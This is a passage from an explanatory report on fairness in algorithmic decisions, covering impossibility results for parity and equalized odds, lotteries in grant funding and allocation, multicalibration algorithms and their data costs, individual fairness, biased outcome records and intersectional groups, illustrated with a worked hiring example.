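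They also counted how many criteria it takes to account for 90% of the squared distance between the two groups' data. When they chose the best criteria without looking at the difference itself, they needed 12 on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on the Californian data. A single criterion built from the difference accounted for everything except noise. So an auditor does better to search for the difference directly than to work through a list of averages. One way is to train a model to predict sex from the cleaned files.

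### What clean files can still predict

Files that reveal nothing about sex can still predict who would do the job well. In this invented example, as in the report's first one, 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men would do well:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 50 | 50 |
| Would do well among these | 35 | 45 |
| Failed the test | 50 | 50 |
| Would do well among these | 5 | 15 |

Half of each sex passed, so knowing someone's test result doesn't help predict their sex. Yet 80 of the 100 people who passed would do well, compared with 20 of the 100 who failed. An employer who accepts everyone who passed satisfies parity.

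It does not satisfy equalized odds. Among people who would do well, it accepts 87.5% of women and 75% of men, and among those who would not, 25% of women and 12.5% of men. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If two groups have different base rates (the share with Y = 1), then features with the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each outcome, carry no information about the outcome.

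For a yes-or-no decision, this follows from a line of arithmetic. A group's acceptance rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the rest of the group times its false positive rate. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), then

gap in acceptance rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

When the base rates differ, the acceptance gap can be zero only if TPR = FPR. The classifier then accepts people who would do well at the same rate as people who would not.

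The paper's abstract states the result more broadly than the theorem does, as if removing group information always destroyed the predictive signal. The theorem requires removing it both overall and within each outcome, while the exception to the impossibility theorem requires removing it only overall. Features can therefore guarantee parity and still be useful, but not if they must also guarantee equalized odds.

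For partial removal, Matsui Smola and Smola derive a frontier. Let ε be the gap in acceptance rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In each group,

TPR − FPR ≤ (ε + ρ) / gap in base rates

The left side measures the predictive signal. In the table, ε is zero, ρ is 12.5 points and the base rates differ by 20 points, so the limit is 62.5 points. The rule reaches this limit exactly for women (87.5 − 25) and for men (75 − 12.5).

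On real data, they computed the most signal a rule can keep with equal error rates. The last column below is the product of the other two, and gives the acceptance gap that such a rule must have:

| Dataset | Gap in base rates (points) | Signal with equal error rates (points) | Acceptance gap required (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.9 | 63.3 | 12.6 |
| COMPAS | 13.2 | 30.6 | 4.0 |
| Californian income data | 8.6 | 63.6 | 5.5 |

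Existing methods for learning fair features mostly fell short of the frontier, giving up more fairness than their signal required. When Matsui Smola and Smola applied their own rule to new rows, its unfairness was 9% above the minimum on Adult and 0.5% above it on the Californian data. COMPAS has too few rows to tell whether the rule reached the minimum.

An employer can shrink the acceptance gap further by giving the same answer to a random fraction of applicants. Doing this for half the applicants halves both the gap and the signal, while the error rates stay equal across groups.

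### Giving everyone the same answer

If the employer extends this to all applicants, both the gap and the signal are zero, which is the theorem's second exception. But giving everybody the same decision is impractical when the good is scarce. An employer with 200 applicants and 50 posts can't accept everybody, and rejecting everybody leaves the posts empty.

Constant decisions make more sense at an early stage of a process. An employer that uses a classifier only to choose whom to interview could instead interview every applicant. It would have to pay for the extra interviews and still choose among the people interviewed. If it uses a deterministic rule to choose, the theorem applies to that rule.

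### Lotteries among people who deserve the same

Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, argue from moral philosophy that a procedure that makes mistakes can be fair to every morally arbitrary group only if it is a lottery or treats everyone alike.

Their main example is a criminal trial. What defendants deserve depends only on whether they are guilty, so every other trait is morally arbitrary. The trial is fair to groups if no arbitrary trait affects the chance of acquittal among innocent defendants or among guilty ones. This is equalized odds, except that Y is what the defendant actually deserves, not the label recorded in a dataset.

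Suppose the trial is deterministic, so that some set of facts settles each verdict. These facts include the evidence, but also things that ought not to matter, such as how the defendant speaks or whether the judge is hungry. Let X = 1 if the facts lead to acquittal and X = 0 if they lead to conviction.

If the court acquits all the innocent and nobody else, the procedure is perfect and fair to every group. Otherwise, X differs from innocence for some defendants. Suppose X = 1 for 90 of 100 innocent defendants. The court acquits all 90 and sends the other 10 to prison, so an innocent person's chance of acquittal is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. Because X is not innocence, these groups are morally arbitrary by definition, and the trial is unfair to the second group. The argument does not apply to a coin toss, because no facts about the case settle the verdict before the toss.

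This is the earlier argument about accepted and rejected applicants, applied among people who deserve the same outcome. Unlike a demand for parity, it allows an exception for perfect procedures. Procedures that avoid one kind of error are a partial exception. A court that never convicts an innocent person is fair to the innocent in every group, even if it wrongly acquits some of the guilty. Likewise, an employer could satisfy equal opportunity in every group by accepting enough applicants to include everyone who would do well.

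One could object that X is not arbitrary, because in any reasonable court the defendants whose facts lead to acquittal are more often innocent than the others. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex can also be correlated with guilt. In their invented example, a third of male defendants and an eighth of female defendants are guilty. Most people would still think it unfair to decide verdicts by sex, so a correlation with the just outcome doesn't make a criterion acceptable. Cangiotti and Loi say the challenge is to explain how X differs from sex.

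The reply shows that correlation is not enough, but it does not rule out other differences. For example, a fingerprint on the weapon, unlike a defendant's sex, is there because of what somebody did. Someone who accepts that distinction can call the fingerprint a legitimate ground for a verdict and the judge's hunger an arbitrary one. The argument then applies only to the hunger.

Cangiotti and Loi take the result as a reason to look for a theory of which traits are morally arbitrary, one that doesn't simply count every trait other than desert as arbitrary. They don't recommend convicting people by coin toss, and they note that randomness can look like the opposite of what justice should achieve.

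### Why the odds must be equal

A lottery whose odds depend on the applicant's file does not escape the impossibility. Let a(x) be the probability of acceptance for file x. Take two types of file with different odds, a₁ and a₂, and different chances of belonging to a woman, q₁ and q₂. In the group made of these two types, with shares w and 1 − w,

Cov(a, q | G) = w·(1 − w)·(a₁ − a₂)·(q₁ − q₂)

None of these factors is zero, so women and men in that group have unequal chances of being accepted. For example, suppose the four-type employer gave type 1 a 60% chance and type 4 a 40% chance, instead of accepting all of type 1 and none of type 4. In the group made of these two types, women would have a 56% chance and men a 44% chance. Randomising would cut the gap from 60 percentage points to 12.

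Parity in every group therefore requires any two types with different q to have the same odds. If the files reveal anything about sex, at least two types differ in q, and these two must share the same odds. Every other type differs in q from at least one of the two, so it must have those odds as well. Only a lottery with equal odds for all is left. (A deterministic rule can offer equal odds only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, so this also proves the impossibility theorem again, though without its estimate of the size of the failure.)

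A lottery that gives everyone the same chance can still accept groups at different rates. If 10 women and 10 men each have a 50% chance, the two acceptance rates will differ by 30 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. The winners also form a group with a 100% acceptance rate, but Cangiotti and Loi exclude it because it depends on the outcome and not on anything that existed before the draw. An employer who relies on this exception is promising equal chances, so an auditor has to inspect the draw as well as its results.

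The draw must also be independent of the files. A computer that picks winners by their application numbers is a deterministic classifier if the numbers count as features. Cangiotti and Loi similarly argue that a coin toss counts as deterministic if the description of a case includes everything that makes the coin land heads.

A lottery with unequal odds is more useful when the guarantee covers only a named attribute. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that a deterministic classifier can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data, but that a randomised classifier can do so under mild assumptions. The employer in the report's first example satisfied equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because its false positive rate was lower for women than for men. It could satisfy both by randomly accepting 94% of the women its classifier accepts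 and 17% of the women it rejects, which would make the true and false positive rates for women match those for men.

The employer achieves this by making worse decisions about women. It can now expect to accept 15 of the 60 women who would not do well, up from 6. Tang and Zhang point out that adjusting a finished classifier in this way never does better than the original did for its worst-served group, and often does worse. They also warn that people may object to the use of chance in high-stakes decisions, where the outcome for each individual matters.

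### Partial lotteries for scarce goods

A lottery with equal odds for every applicant ignores qualifications, so organisations that draw lots usually do so for only part of the decision. For the British Academy's Small Research Grants, Fellows first check which applications meet a quality threshold, and the academy then draws lots to choose which of these to fund. It introduced the draw as a trial to make the process simpler and more transparent and to reduce the burden on assessors, and has since extended it.

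All applications that meet the threshold have equal odds in the lottery, so parity holds in every group of them. But the threshold is itself a deterministic classifier. Suppose the four-type employer has 100 posts and draws lots among the 200 applicants who passed the test. This halves everyone's chances. In the group of types 1 and 4, women's chances fall from 80% to 40% and men's from 20% to 10%. The gap is half as large, but women are still four times as likely to get a post.

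Partial lotteries therefore need other arguments in their favour. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues that a draw saves time and accepts that luck has always played a part in choosing among proposals above a certain quality. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) reports that supporters also expect draws to encourage high-risk research and reduce the effect of reviewers' bias. It lists the Swiss National Science Foundation, the European Research Council and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have adopted such draws. *Improving on a Lottery* (2025) adds that a fixed cut-off gives people near it a strong incentive to manipulate what they report, and that gradually changing odds weaken this incentive.

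In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) make a moral case for lotteries, using the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that she get it. Suppose two patients need one kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. Always giving it to the first leaves the second with no chance of getting it, although her claim is nearly as strong. Broome proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

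Brad Hooker objects to Broome's view in cases where one claim is much stronger than another. If the survival chances were 99% and 1%, a weighted lottery could still give the kidney to the second patient, which would be very unfair to the first. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. In one version, half the goods go to the people with the strongest claims, and a weighted lottery among those with the next strongest claims allocates the rest.

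They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, imagining a programme that had room for a quarter of them and was meant for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Picking the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. The partial lottery lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points. The small drop makes sense, since predictions that are wrong more than a third of the time can't separate people near the cut-off very well.

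Jain and colleagues also worry about people whom every decision maker rejects, which can happen when many employers buy the same screening software. In their simulations with more than two decision makers, a partial lottery lowered expected benefit by 2% and the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20%. This is a separate reason for drawing lots, because a single employer's parity figures would not reveal the problem. A weighted lottery still passes on any bias in the scores that set the weights, because people whose scores are too low get lower odds.

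One argument against partial lotteries is that they can produce worse results than a deterministic rule. *Improving on a Lottery* notes that when the only aim is to maximize the average outcome, the best rule is typically deterministic. A mixture of two rules gives a weighted average of their results, so it can't beat the better of the two. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that giving every proposal above a threshold equal odds can mean funding one while rejecting another that is clearly stronger.

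Goldberg and colleagues found that existing lottery designs are also unstable. In peer review data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss funder, changing one review by a single point could change an applicant's chance of acceptance by more than 0.3. In their alternative, the chance rises in a straight line with the score, between a level that guarantees rejection and one that guarantees acceptance. With two awards for four candidates, the chances might be 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. This removes the sudden jumps, but because people's chances still depend on their scores, it cannot achieve parity for every group if the scores carry any information about sex.

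Public support for lotteries is also uncertain. Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, reports that San Francisco parents dislike the lottery for elementary school places but expect to dislike its replacement even more.

Jain and colleagues advocate lotteries but exclude criminal justice from their proposal, so they would not use one in Cangiotti and Loi's example, the criminal trial. A court must decide whether the accusation against each defendant is true, and defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals.

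## Choosing a fairness measure that many groups can share

Cleaned files, constant decisions and equal-odds lotteries all stop an employer from making full use of its application files. An employer that wants to use everything in them can instead switch to calibration, the fairness measure that the defenders of COMPAS relied on. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. Unlike parity, calibration can hold in every group at once.

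### A score that is calibrated everywhere

Write p*(x) for P(Y = 1 | x), the true chance that an applicant with file x would do the job well. Take any group G that the files define, and look at its members whose true chance is v. Each of them has a chance v of doing well, so on average a share v of them will:

E[Y | G, p* = v] = E[p*(x) | G, p* = v] = v

This is the definition of calibration, and the argument holds for any group G. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore use the true probabilities as their benchmark.

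Suppose that in the four-type example, applicants who passed the test have a 0.9 chance of doing well and those who failed have a 0.3 chance, whether or not they had a career break. The employer scores everyone correctly and accepts scores above 0.5, which means accepting everyone who passed, as before. The expected results in the two halves of the pool are:

| Half of the pool | Would do well, score 0.9 | Would do well, score 0.3 | Women accepted | Men accepted |
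|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types 1 and 4 | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Types 2 and 3 | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The scores are exactly right in both halves, although acceptance rates differ by 60 points in each.

The guarantee covers only groups that can be defined using the information in the files, and these files don't record sex. Suppose the women of type 1 had a 0.95 chance of doing well and the men a 0.7 chance. Then 76 of the 80 women and 14 of the 20 men would do well, which is 90 out of 100, so 0.9 would still be the correct score for the type. But that score would be too low for the women and too high for the men. An employer that wants calibration for women and men separately has to record sex and let the score depend on it.

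### Why a cut-off brings the gap back

A score with a cut-off is still a deterministic classifier, so the impossibility theorem applies. The cut-off also widens the gap in the scores. Among types 1 and 4, the average score is 0.78 for women and 0.42 for men, a gap of 36 points, but the gap in acceptance after the cut-off is 60 points. Accepting each person with a probability equal to their score would keep the gap at 36 points.

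No other calibrated score could remove that difference. If performance depends only on the file, 78 of the 100 women in this group and 42 of the 100 men would do well. A score calibrated for each sex must have an average equal to that sex's base rate, so the two averages must differ. Matsui Smola and Smola use this argument to prove that when base rates differ, no score can be calibrated in both populations and have the same distribution in both. In the whole pool, 60% of each sex would do well, so this conflict does not arise. But anyone free to choose the group can usually find one in which base rates differ.

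Equal error rates run into a similar obstacle, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan identified in 2017 while the COMPAS dispute was going on. Suppose a calibrated score has the same average, A₁, among women and men who would do well, and the same average, A₀, among those who would not. Each sex's average score is its base rate times A₁ plus the remainder times A₀. Subtracting one sex from the other gives

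gap in base rates = gap in base rates × (A₁ − A₀)

If the base rates differ, A₁ − A₀ must be 1, so the score must be a perfect predictor, with a value of 1 for everyone who would do well and 0 for everyone else. ProPublica and its critics were therefore asking for two properties that no realistic score could have had together.

### Multicalibration

Calibration over the whole population is a weak requirement. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average repayment rate, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated within that community while hurting the members who are able to repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration to prevent this. It requires calibration in every group of a chosen class, which can include overlapping groups and groups within groups.

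The definition allows some error. A score is α-calibrated on a group if we can set aside at most a fraction α of its members so that, for every score v, the remaining people with that score have an average true chance within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on a class of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the class.

Many later papers use an average error instead. For a group G it is

Σ over v of |E[1(x in G) · 1(score = v) · (v − Y)]|

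where 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the largest value over the class must not exceed ε. The average runs over the whole population, so a group's error can never exceed its population share. A guarantee with ε = 0.02 therefore promises nothing to a group that makes up 2% of the population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure error relative to the group's size, but they require every group in the class to have at least some minimum share γ.

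### Finding and correcting a miscalibrated group

Their algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5. It divides the scores into narrow bands, goes through every group in the class, and compares the average score with the average outcome among the group's members in each band (skipping any band with too few of them). If the two averages differ by more than the tolerance, it shifts those people's scores by the difference. It repeats this until it gets through the whole class without a correction, and then replaces the scores in each band with their average.

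To illustrate one correction, suppose the four-type employer starts by giving all 400 applicants a score of 0.6, the share who would do well. This score is calibrated for the pool as a whole. The algorithm then checks the 200 who passed the test. Their average score is 0.6, but 90% of them would do well, so the algorithm adds 0.3 to each of their scores.

Before the correction, every score was 0.3 away from the truth, so the squared errors added up to 400 × 0.09 = 36. The correction reduces the total to 18. It also reveals a problem in the group "everyone", which looked fine before. The people in that group who still have a score of 0.6 are now just the 200 who failed the test, and only 30% of them would do well. The algorithm lowers their scores by 0.3, which reduces the error to zero.

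If the class had contained only "everyone", "career break" and "no career break", the algorithm would have stopped immediately with a score of 0.6 for all. That score would have counted as multicalibrated because 60% of each group would do well.

The algorithm always stops because every correction brings the scores closer to the truth. Suppose it shifts the scores s of n people by δ, the difference between their average true chance and their average score. The total squared error then falls by

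2δ · Σ(p* − s) − n·δ² = 2n·δ² − n·δ² = n·δ²

For the first correction above, this is 200 × 0.09 = 18. The total starts at no more than a quarter of the population size N when everyone begins at 0.5, and it can't fall below zero. If the bands have width λ, the algorithm considers only sets of at least αλγN people and corrects only differences above α. With exact averages, it therefore makes at most 1/(4α³λγ) corrections, which is 25,000 when α, λ and γ are all 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on the number of groups, although a larger class takes longer to search.

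These corrections all move the scores towards the same target, unlike repairs to parity. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that such corrections can multicalibrate an existing predictor with almost no loss of accuracy, and that if the predictions change a lot, they improve. The corrected model is more complicated, however, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

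With real data, the algorithm has to estimate the averages from a sample. If it uses the same sample repeatedly, errors from quirks of that sample can build up, because each correction determines which people the next step examines. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method, the algorithm submits its current average to a checking procedure, which returns "close enough" or, if the average is far off, a slightly noisy estimate. This limits how much the algorithm learns about the particular people in the sample.

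### Why the class still needs a limit

If a score is calibrated in every group, it must equal the true chance of doing well for each file, because the people who share a file are a group and all have the same score. Estimating that chance to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 people with the same file. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million different files, so the employer would need outcomes for about 100 million people, even if applicants were spread evenly over the files. If the files contain exact incomes, the employer may never see the same file twice.

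Apart from the exceptions, no classifier can achieve parity in every group. Calibration in every group is possible, but learning it would take an unrealistic amount of data. A parity guarantee has to exclude groups defined by the decisions themselves, while a calibration guarantee can include them and can cover more groups as data accumulate.

Once the outcomes are known, an auditor may find a set of people who did better than their scores predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed a pattern it could have found, or the people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count the gap as the algorithm's failure only if those people form one of the groups that the fairness guarantee covers.

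### What it costs in data

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration with permitted error ε takes about 1/ε³ labelled examples, and that no method can do better in general. Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε², because it is enough to estimate the population's average outcome and predict that for everyone. The original multicalibration algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷, with its guarantee converted to the same measure of error. At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, multicalibration takes 8,000 examples, ordinary calibration 400 and the original algorithm 1.28 billion.

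The higher data requirement applies when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, even if it grows very slowly. For a fixed list of groups, the requirement is only about 1/ε². Ten overlapping groups, for example, divide the population into at most 1,024 cells, and the average outcome can be estimated in each. The number of cells enters the data requirement as a large constant factor, so this method needs little data only when the list is short.

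The first methods to reach the 1/ε³ rate produced randomised predictors, which could score the same applicant differently on a second try. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, showed that a deterministic predictor can reach the same rate. So calibration, unlike parity in every group, doesn't require randomness.

These methods go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for a very large class. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studies learners that can access the groups only through a standard training procedure, which returns the group that best fits some weighted data. Such a learner needs about d/ε³ examples, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. A learner with unlimited computing power needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With ε = 0.05 and d = 400, the first needs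 3.2 million examples and the second 168,000, again ignoring constants. Okoroafor proves that, for rich enough classes, the extra examples are unavoidable in the worst case.

Okoroafor also found that checking a score can be harder than learning one. For some classes, an algorithm can efficiently learn a multicalibrated score, but unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can efficiently measure the multicalibration error of a score that someone else supplies. The difficulty comes from the absolute values in the definition. A group's score may be too high at 0.3 and too low at 0.7, so the auditor has to try every combination of "too high" and "too low" across the score values.

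The problem is still manageable for a regulator when the score has few possible values. A score with ten values has 1,024 combinations, and a computer can try them all. The regulator could also check a stricter version, called swap multicalibration, which measures the error for the worst group at each score value separately. Okoroafor shows that the same training procedure can estimate this error efficiently. Any score that passes the stricter check is also multicalibrated in the ordinary sense, but failing it does not rule that out.

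### Whether it improves ordinary models

Each correction lowers the squared error, so a model with the lowest possible error should have nothing left to correct. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* applies this idea to neural networks. If a network were miscalibrated for some group, a slightly larger network could include the correction and have lower error, so a large network with the lowest possible error should be multicalibrated for simpler groups. However, the proof assumes idealised training and doesn't determine which groups a particular network will be multicalibrated for.

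Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested multicalibration algorithms in more than 45,000 runs on nine datasets of tables, images and text, each with 10 to 20 groups. On the tables, simple neural networks trained in the usual way had about the same error in their worst group with or without multicalibration. Multicalibration did help large image and language models, and models that were poorly calibrated to begin with. Older methods that adjust scores without using group membership sometimes did nearly as well.

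The comparison was demanding because it took into account that holding back examples for multicalibration's corrections leaves fewer for training the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) uses the result to question whether the multicalibration step is worthwhile, and traces part of the problem to rounding scores into bands at every iteration.

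A newer method avoids that rounding. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The tool trains a set of decision trees to correct the current score, using that score as one of the inputs, and repeats this until the error on held-out data stops falling. The user names features to protect, such as age and country, without having to list groups. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon have since proved that this kind of method can guarantee multicalibration for the worst group in a class if the trees are expressive enough, though it doesn't necessarily need less data. The scores still have to be rounded once at the end.

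On 11 public datasets, Tax and colleagues measured how much each method reduced the error in the worst group:

| Method | Many groups built from the features | Short list of chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| One round of shallow trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression (ignores groups) | 9.6% | 16% |

The advantage over the one-round method nearly disappears on the short list, where that method knew the groups and MCGrad did not. The starting model also matters. It was a logistic regression, which adds up the effects of the features and can easily miss combinations of them, so there was more to correct than in Hansen and colleagues' neural networks. The amount of data seems to matter too. MCGrad cut the error by 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people but by only 2.8% on the smallest, which had about 11,000. (The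 error here is the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, so small datasets show less of it in the first place.)

MCGrad was also tested on Meta's live systems, where the starting models were stronger. In 24 of 27 online tests, it significantly outperformed the existing version, which was also built from decision trees and already had a standard calibration step. Among 120 models on another platform, 86% became better calibrated overall. These results are a good reason to try the tool, but they measure performance across all users and don't show that any particular group is better off.

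The experiments suggest measuring a model's calibration on each group before correcting it. If a well-trained model is already calibrated well enough for the chosen groups, the held-back data may be more useful for training.

### Similar people, similar treatment

Individual fairness avoids naming groups altogether. Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012, partly because a classifier can satisfy statistical parity while treating people inside a group badly. It requires that similar people get similar treatment. For any two people a and b,

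D(M(a), M(b)) ≤ d(a, b)

Here d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, M is the rule, and D measures how differently M treats them.

Individual fairness doesn't combine well with yes-or-no decisions. If treatment counts as 0 or 1, any two people less than 1 apart must get the same decision. If a chain of applicants, each less than 1 from the next, connects the best to the worst, everyone in the chain must get the same decision. It therefore suits scores, or lottery odds that change gradually.

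It also allows large differences between groups. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their true chances of doing well. Applicants who passed the test are then 0.6 away from those who failed, so the employer may give them odds of 0.8 and 0.2. Among types 1 and 4, women would have a 68% chance of acceptance and men a 32% chance. (Using this distance also requires knowing the true chances, which brings back the problem of learning them.)

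*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) shows that someone can deliberately harm a group without breaking the rule. The rule limits only the differences between people's scores, so it allows lowering every score by the same amount. If one group's scores are mostly between 60 and 70 and the cut-off is 60, taking 10 points off everyone rejects nearly all of that group, while people with scores of 80 are still accepted.

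Another of Räz's constructions reverses the order of people within a range of scores. Scores below 60 stay the same, a score x between 60 and 70 becomes 120 − x, and scores above 70 fall by 20. Someone with 62 now has 58 and someone with 69 has 51, so the stronger candidate ranks lower. No two people end up further apart than before, so a rule that was individually fair is still individually fair. If most people in that range belong to one group, the group's weaker members will be chosen ahead of its stronger ones, and the poor results of those chosen may later seem to justify discrimination.

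These manipulations hurt anyone else in the same score range, so they work best when groups are concentrated in different ranges. Räz notes that adding a group measure such as parity would detect some of them.

The choice of distance can also hide harm. Suppose the employer treats a career break as a big difference between applicants. It could then give type 3 a 90% chance and type 1 a 30% chance, and reject the others, even though types 1 and 3 passed the same test and are equally likely to do well. Women would have a 21% chance on average and men 39%, but an auditor who accepted the distance would find nothing wrong.

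Dwork and colleagues see the choice of distance as a strength, because it makes people discuss openly what counts as similar. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, also say it is crucial to choose the distance carefully. But individual fairness still requires someone to decide whom to protect. Whoever sets the distance decides whether a career break should count against someone, and that decision is easier to overlook in a formula than in a list of groups.

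### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, so it can't reveal a bias in the records. Suppose the employer learns who did well from managers' ratings, and managers give bad ratings to a third of the women who did well. The true chances are the same as before, but the records differ:

| Type | Women | Men | True chance of doing well | Chance of a good rating |
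|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.3 | 0.28 |

A score equal to the last column is calibrated against the ratings in every group that the files define. With a cut-off of 0.7, the employer accepts only type 3, who make up 10% of women and 40% of men. With correct scores, the employer would accept types 1 and 3, who together make up 50% of each sex. Collecting more ratings would only make the employer more confident in the wrong scores.

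Parity doesn't use outcomes, so biased ratings can't distort it. Comparing acceptance rates for women and men would show the 30-point gap. This is the main argument for parity where past outcomes reflect discrimination. Proving that the ratings are biased still requires other evidence, because a real difference in performance could produce the same gap.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration doesn't address unfair data. They accept that even a perfect predictor may need correction, for example when a group's salaries are low because of past discrimination. They imagine supporters of equalizing rates replying to critics that it does contradict the true probabilities, and is meant to.

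Missing outcomes are a separate problem with a partial remedy. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate calibration from one sample of people known to have the outcome and another of people whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose the employer knows that 60% of applicants would do well and that 37.5% of known good workers are type 1. Then 0.6 × 0.375 = 22.5% of applicants are type 1 and would do well. Type 1 makes up 25% of applicants, so a type 1 applicant has a 0.225/0.25 = 90% chance of doing well.

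In their experiments, such estimates could track those from complete data. But the method needs the overall rate of 60% from another source, and the known good workers must be a random sample of everyone who would do well. An employer's current staff are not a random sample, because the employer chose them.

### When decisions depend on risk

Calibration is easier to justify when the outcome is well measured and people need to know their actual risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. If the company flagged equal shares of both populations as high-risk, it would either miss Ashkenazi customers who need the warning or alarm other people needlessly. Multicalibration also stops the company from relying on ancestry alone, because the scores must be calibrated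 for identifiable groups within each population.

Okoroafor's example is a hospital that uses a risk score to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. If the score is too low for older patients from one clinic, they will get fewer visits than equally sick patients elsewhere. A calibration check for that group would find the error, but a parity check might miss it, since older patients could be getting as many visits as everyone else while needing more.

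Requiring parity within ever smaller groups can also be unfair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues borrow an example from Dwork and colleagues in which the strongest students of one population apply to study engineering and the strongest of another apply to business. Admitting both populations at equal rates within each subject would turn away well-qualified applicants from both.

An organisation can also combine the two measures by learning a multicalibrated score first and then imposing parity on the decisions. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) proves that a score multicalibrated for a suitable class can be turned into a classifier that satisfies the chosen parity constraints and is as accurate as the best fair model in a comparison set. The result holds for overlapping groups, such as those defined by race, gender and income. The parity constraints cover only the groups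 the organisation has named, but the score can be calibrated for many more.

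## Choosing which groups to protect

Before an organisation can promise parity, it has to choose which attributes define the groups it will compare and how to combine them. An employer could take its attributes from a statute, from the divisions that matter most in the surrounding society, or from the history of who was kept out of the job. It could then protect the groups defined by each attribute separately, by every combination of attributes, or by any simple rule.

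### Counting the combinations

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, suggest that a typical census or survey might offer 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. Combining these gives 6 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 2,520 groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups for Europe, using three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. They call this count conservative because it omits age and Europe has more ethnic groups and nationalities than they included.

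Most groups that people talk about include more than one cell. "Black Muslims", for example, leaves country of origin and sexual orientation open. If each attribute may be left open, Wu and colleagues' lists give 7 × 8 × 21 × 4 = 4,704 groups, including the whole population.

When every cell has exactly the same acceptance rate, the larger groups have it too. But if a measure gives small groups less weight, every cell can stay within a limit that a larger group exceeds. Suppose the 2,520 cells are equally large, and the employer promises only that no cell will score above 0.01 on Kearns and colleagues' measure (a group's share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate). Each cell holds 0.04% of the applicants, so none can score above 0.0004. The employer could reject every member of one religion and still keep its promise. If it accepted 60% of everyone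 else, the overall rate would be 50%, and that religion would score 1/6 × 0.5, or about 0.083. With this measure, the class has to include the larger groups as well as the cells.

The small groups remain unprotected. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this violates "minimal justice", the requirement that the standard of fairness be no lower for groups that have historically faced discrimination. Minimal justice doesn't require giving these groups extra weight, but any standard is hard to check when a group is small.

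A simple rule can also define groups that no single combination of attributes describes. For example, a rule could give people one point each for being a woman, being over 50 and having a disability, and define the group as everyone with at least two points. This group includes people with several of these disadvantages, whichever ones they have. Kearns and colleagues used groups of this kind, defined by a weighted sum with a cut-off.

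In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prefer to define groups by combinations of traits rather than weighted sums. A search for the worst-treated group then returns one clearly described group, which helps in designing a remedy, while a search over weighted sums may return parts of several groups. Every combination can also be written as a weighted sum with a cut-off, so the class of combinations is smaller and constrains the classifier less. But combinations need boundaries for traits such as age. The law sometimes sets one, as American employment law does at 40.

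### When fixing the overall gap makes a smaller one worse

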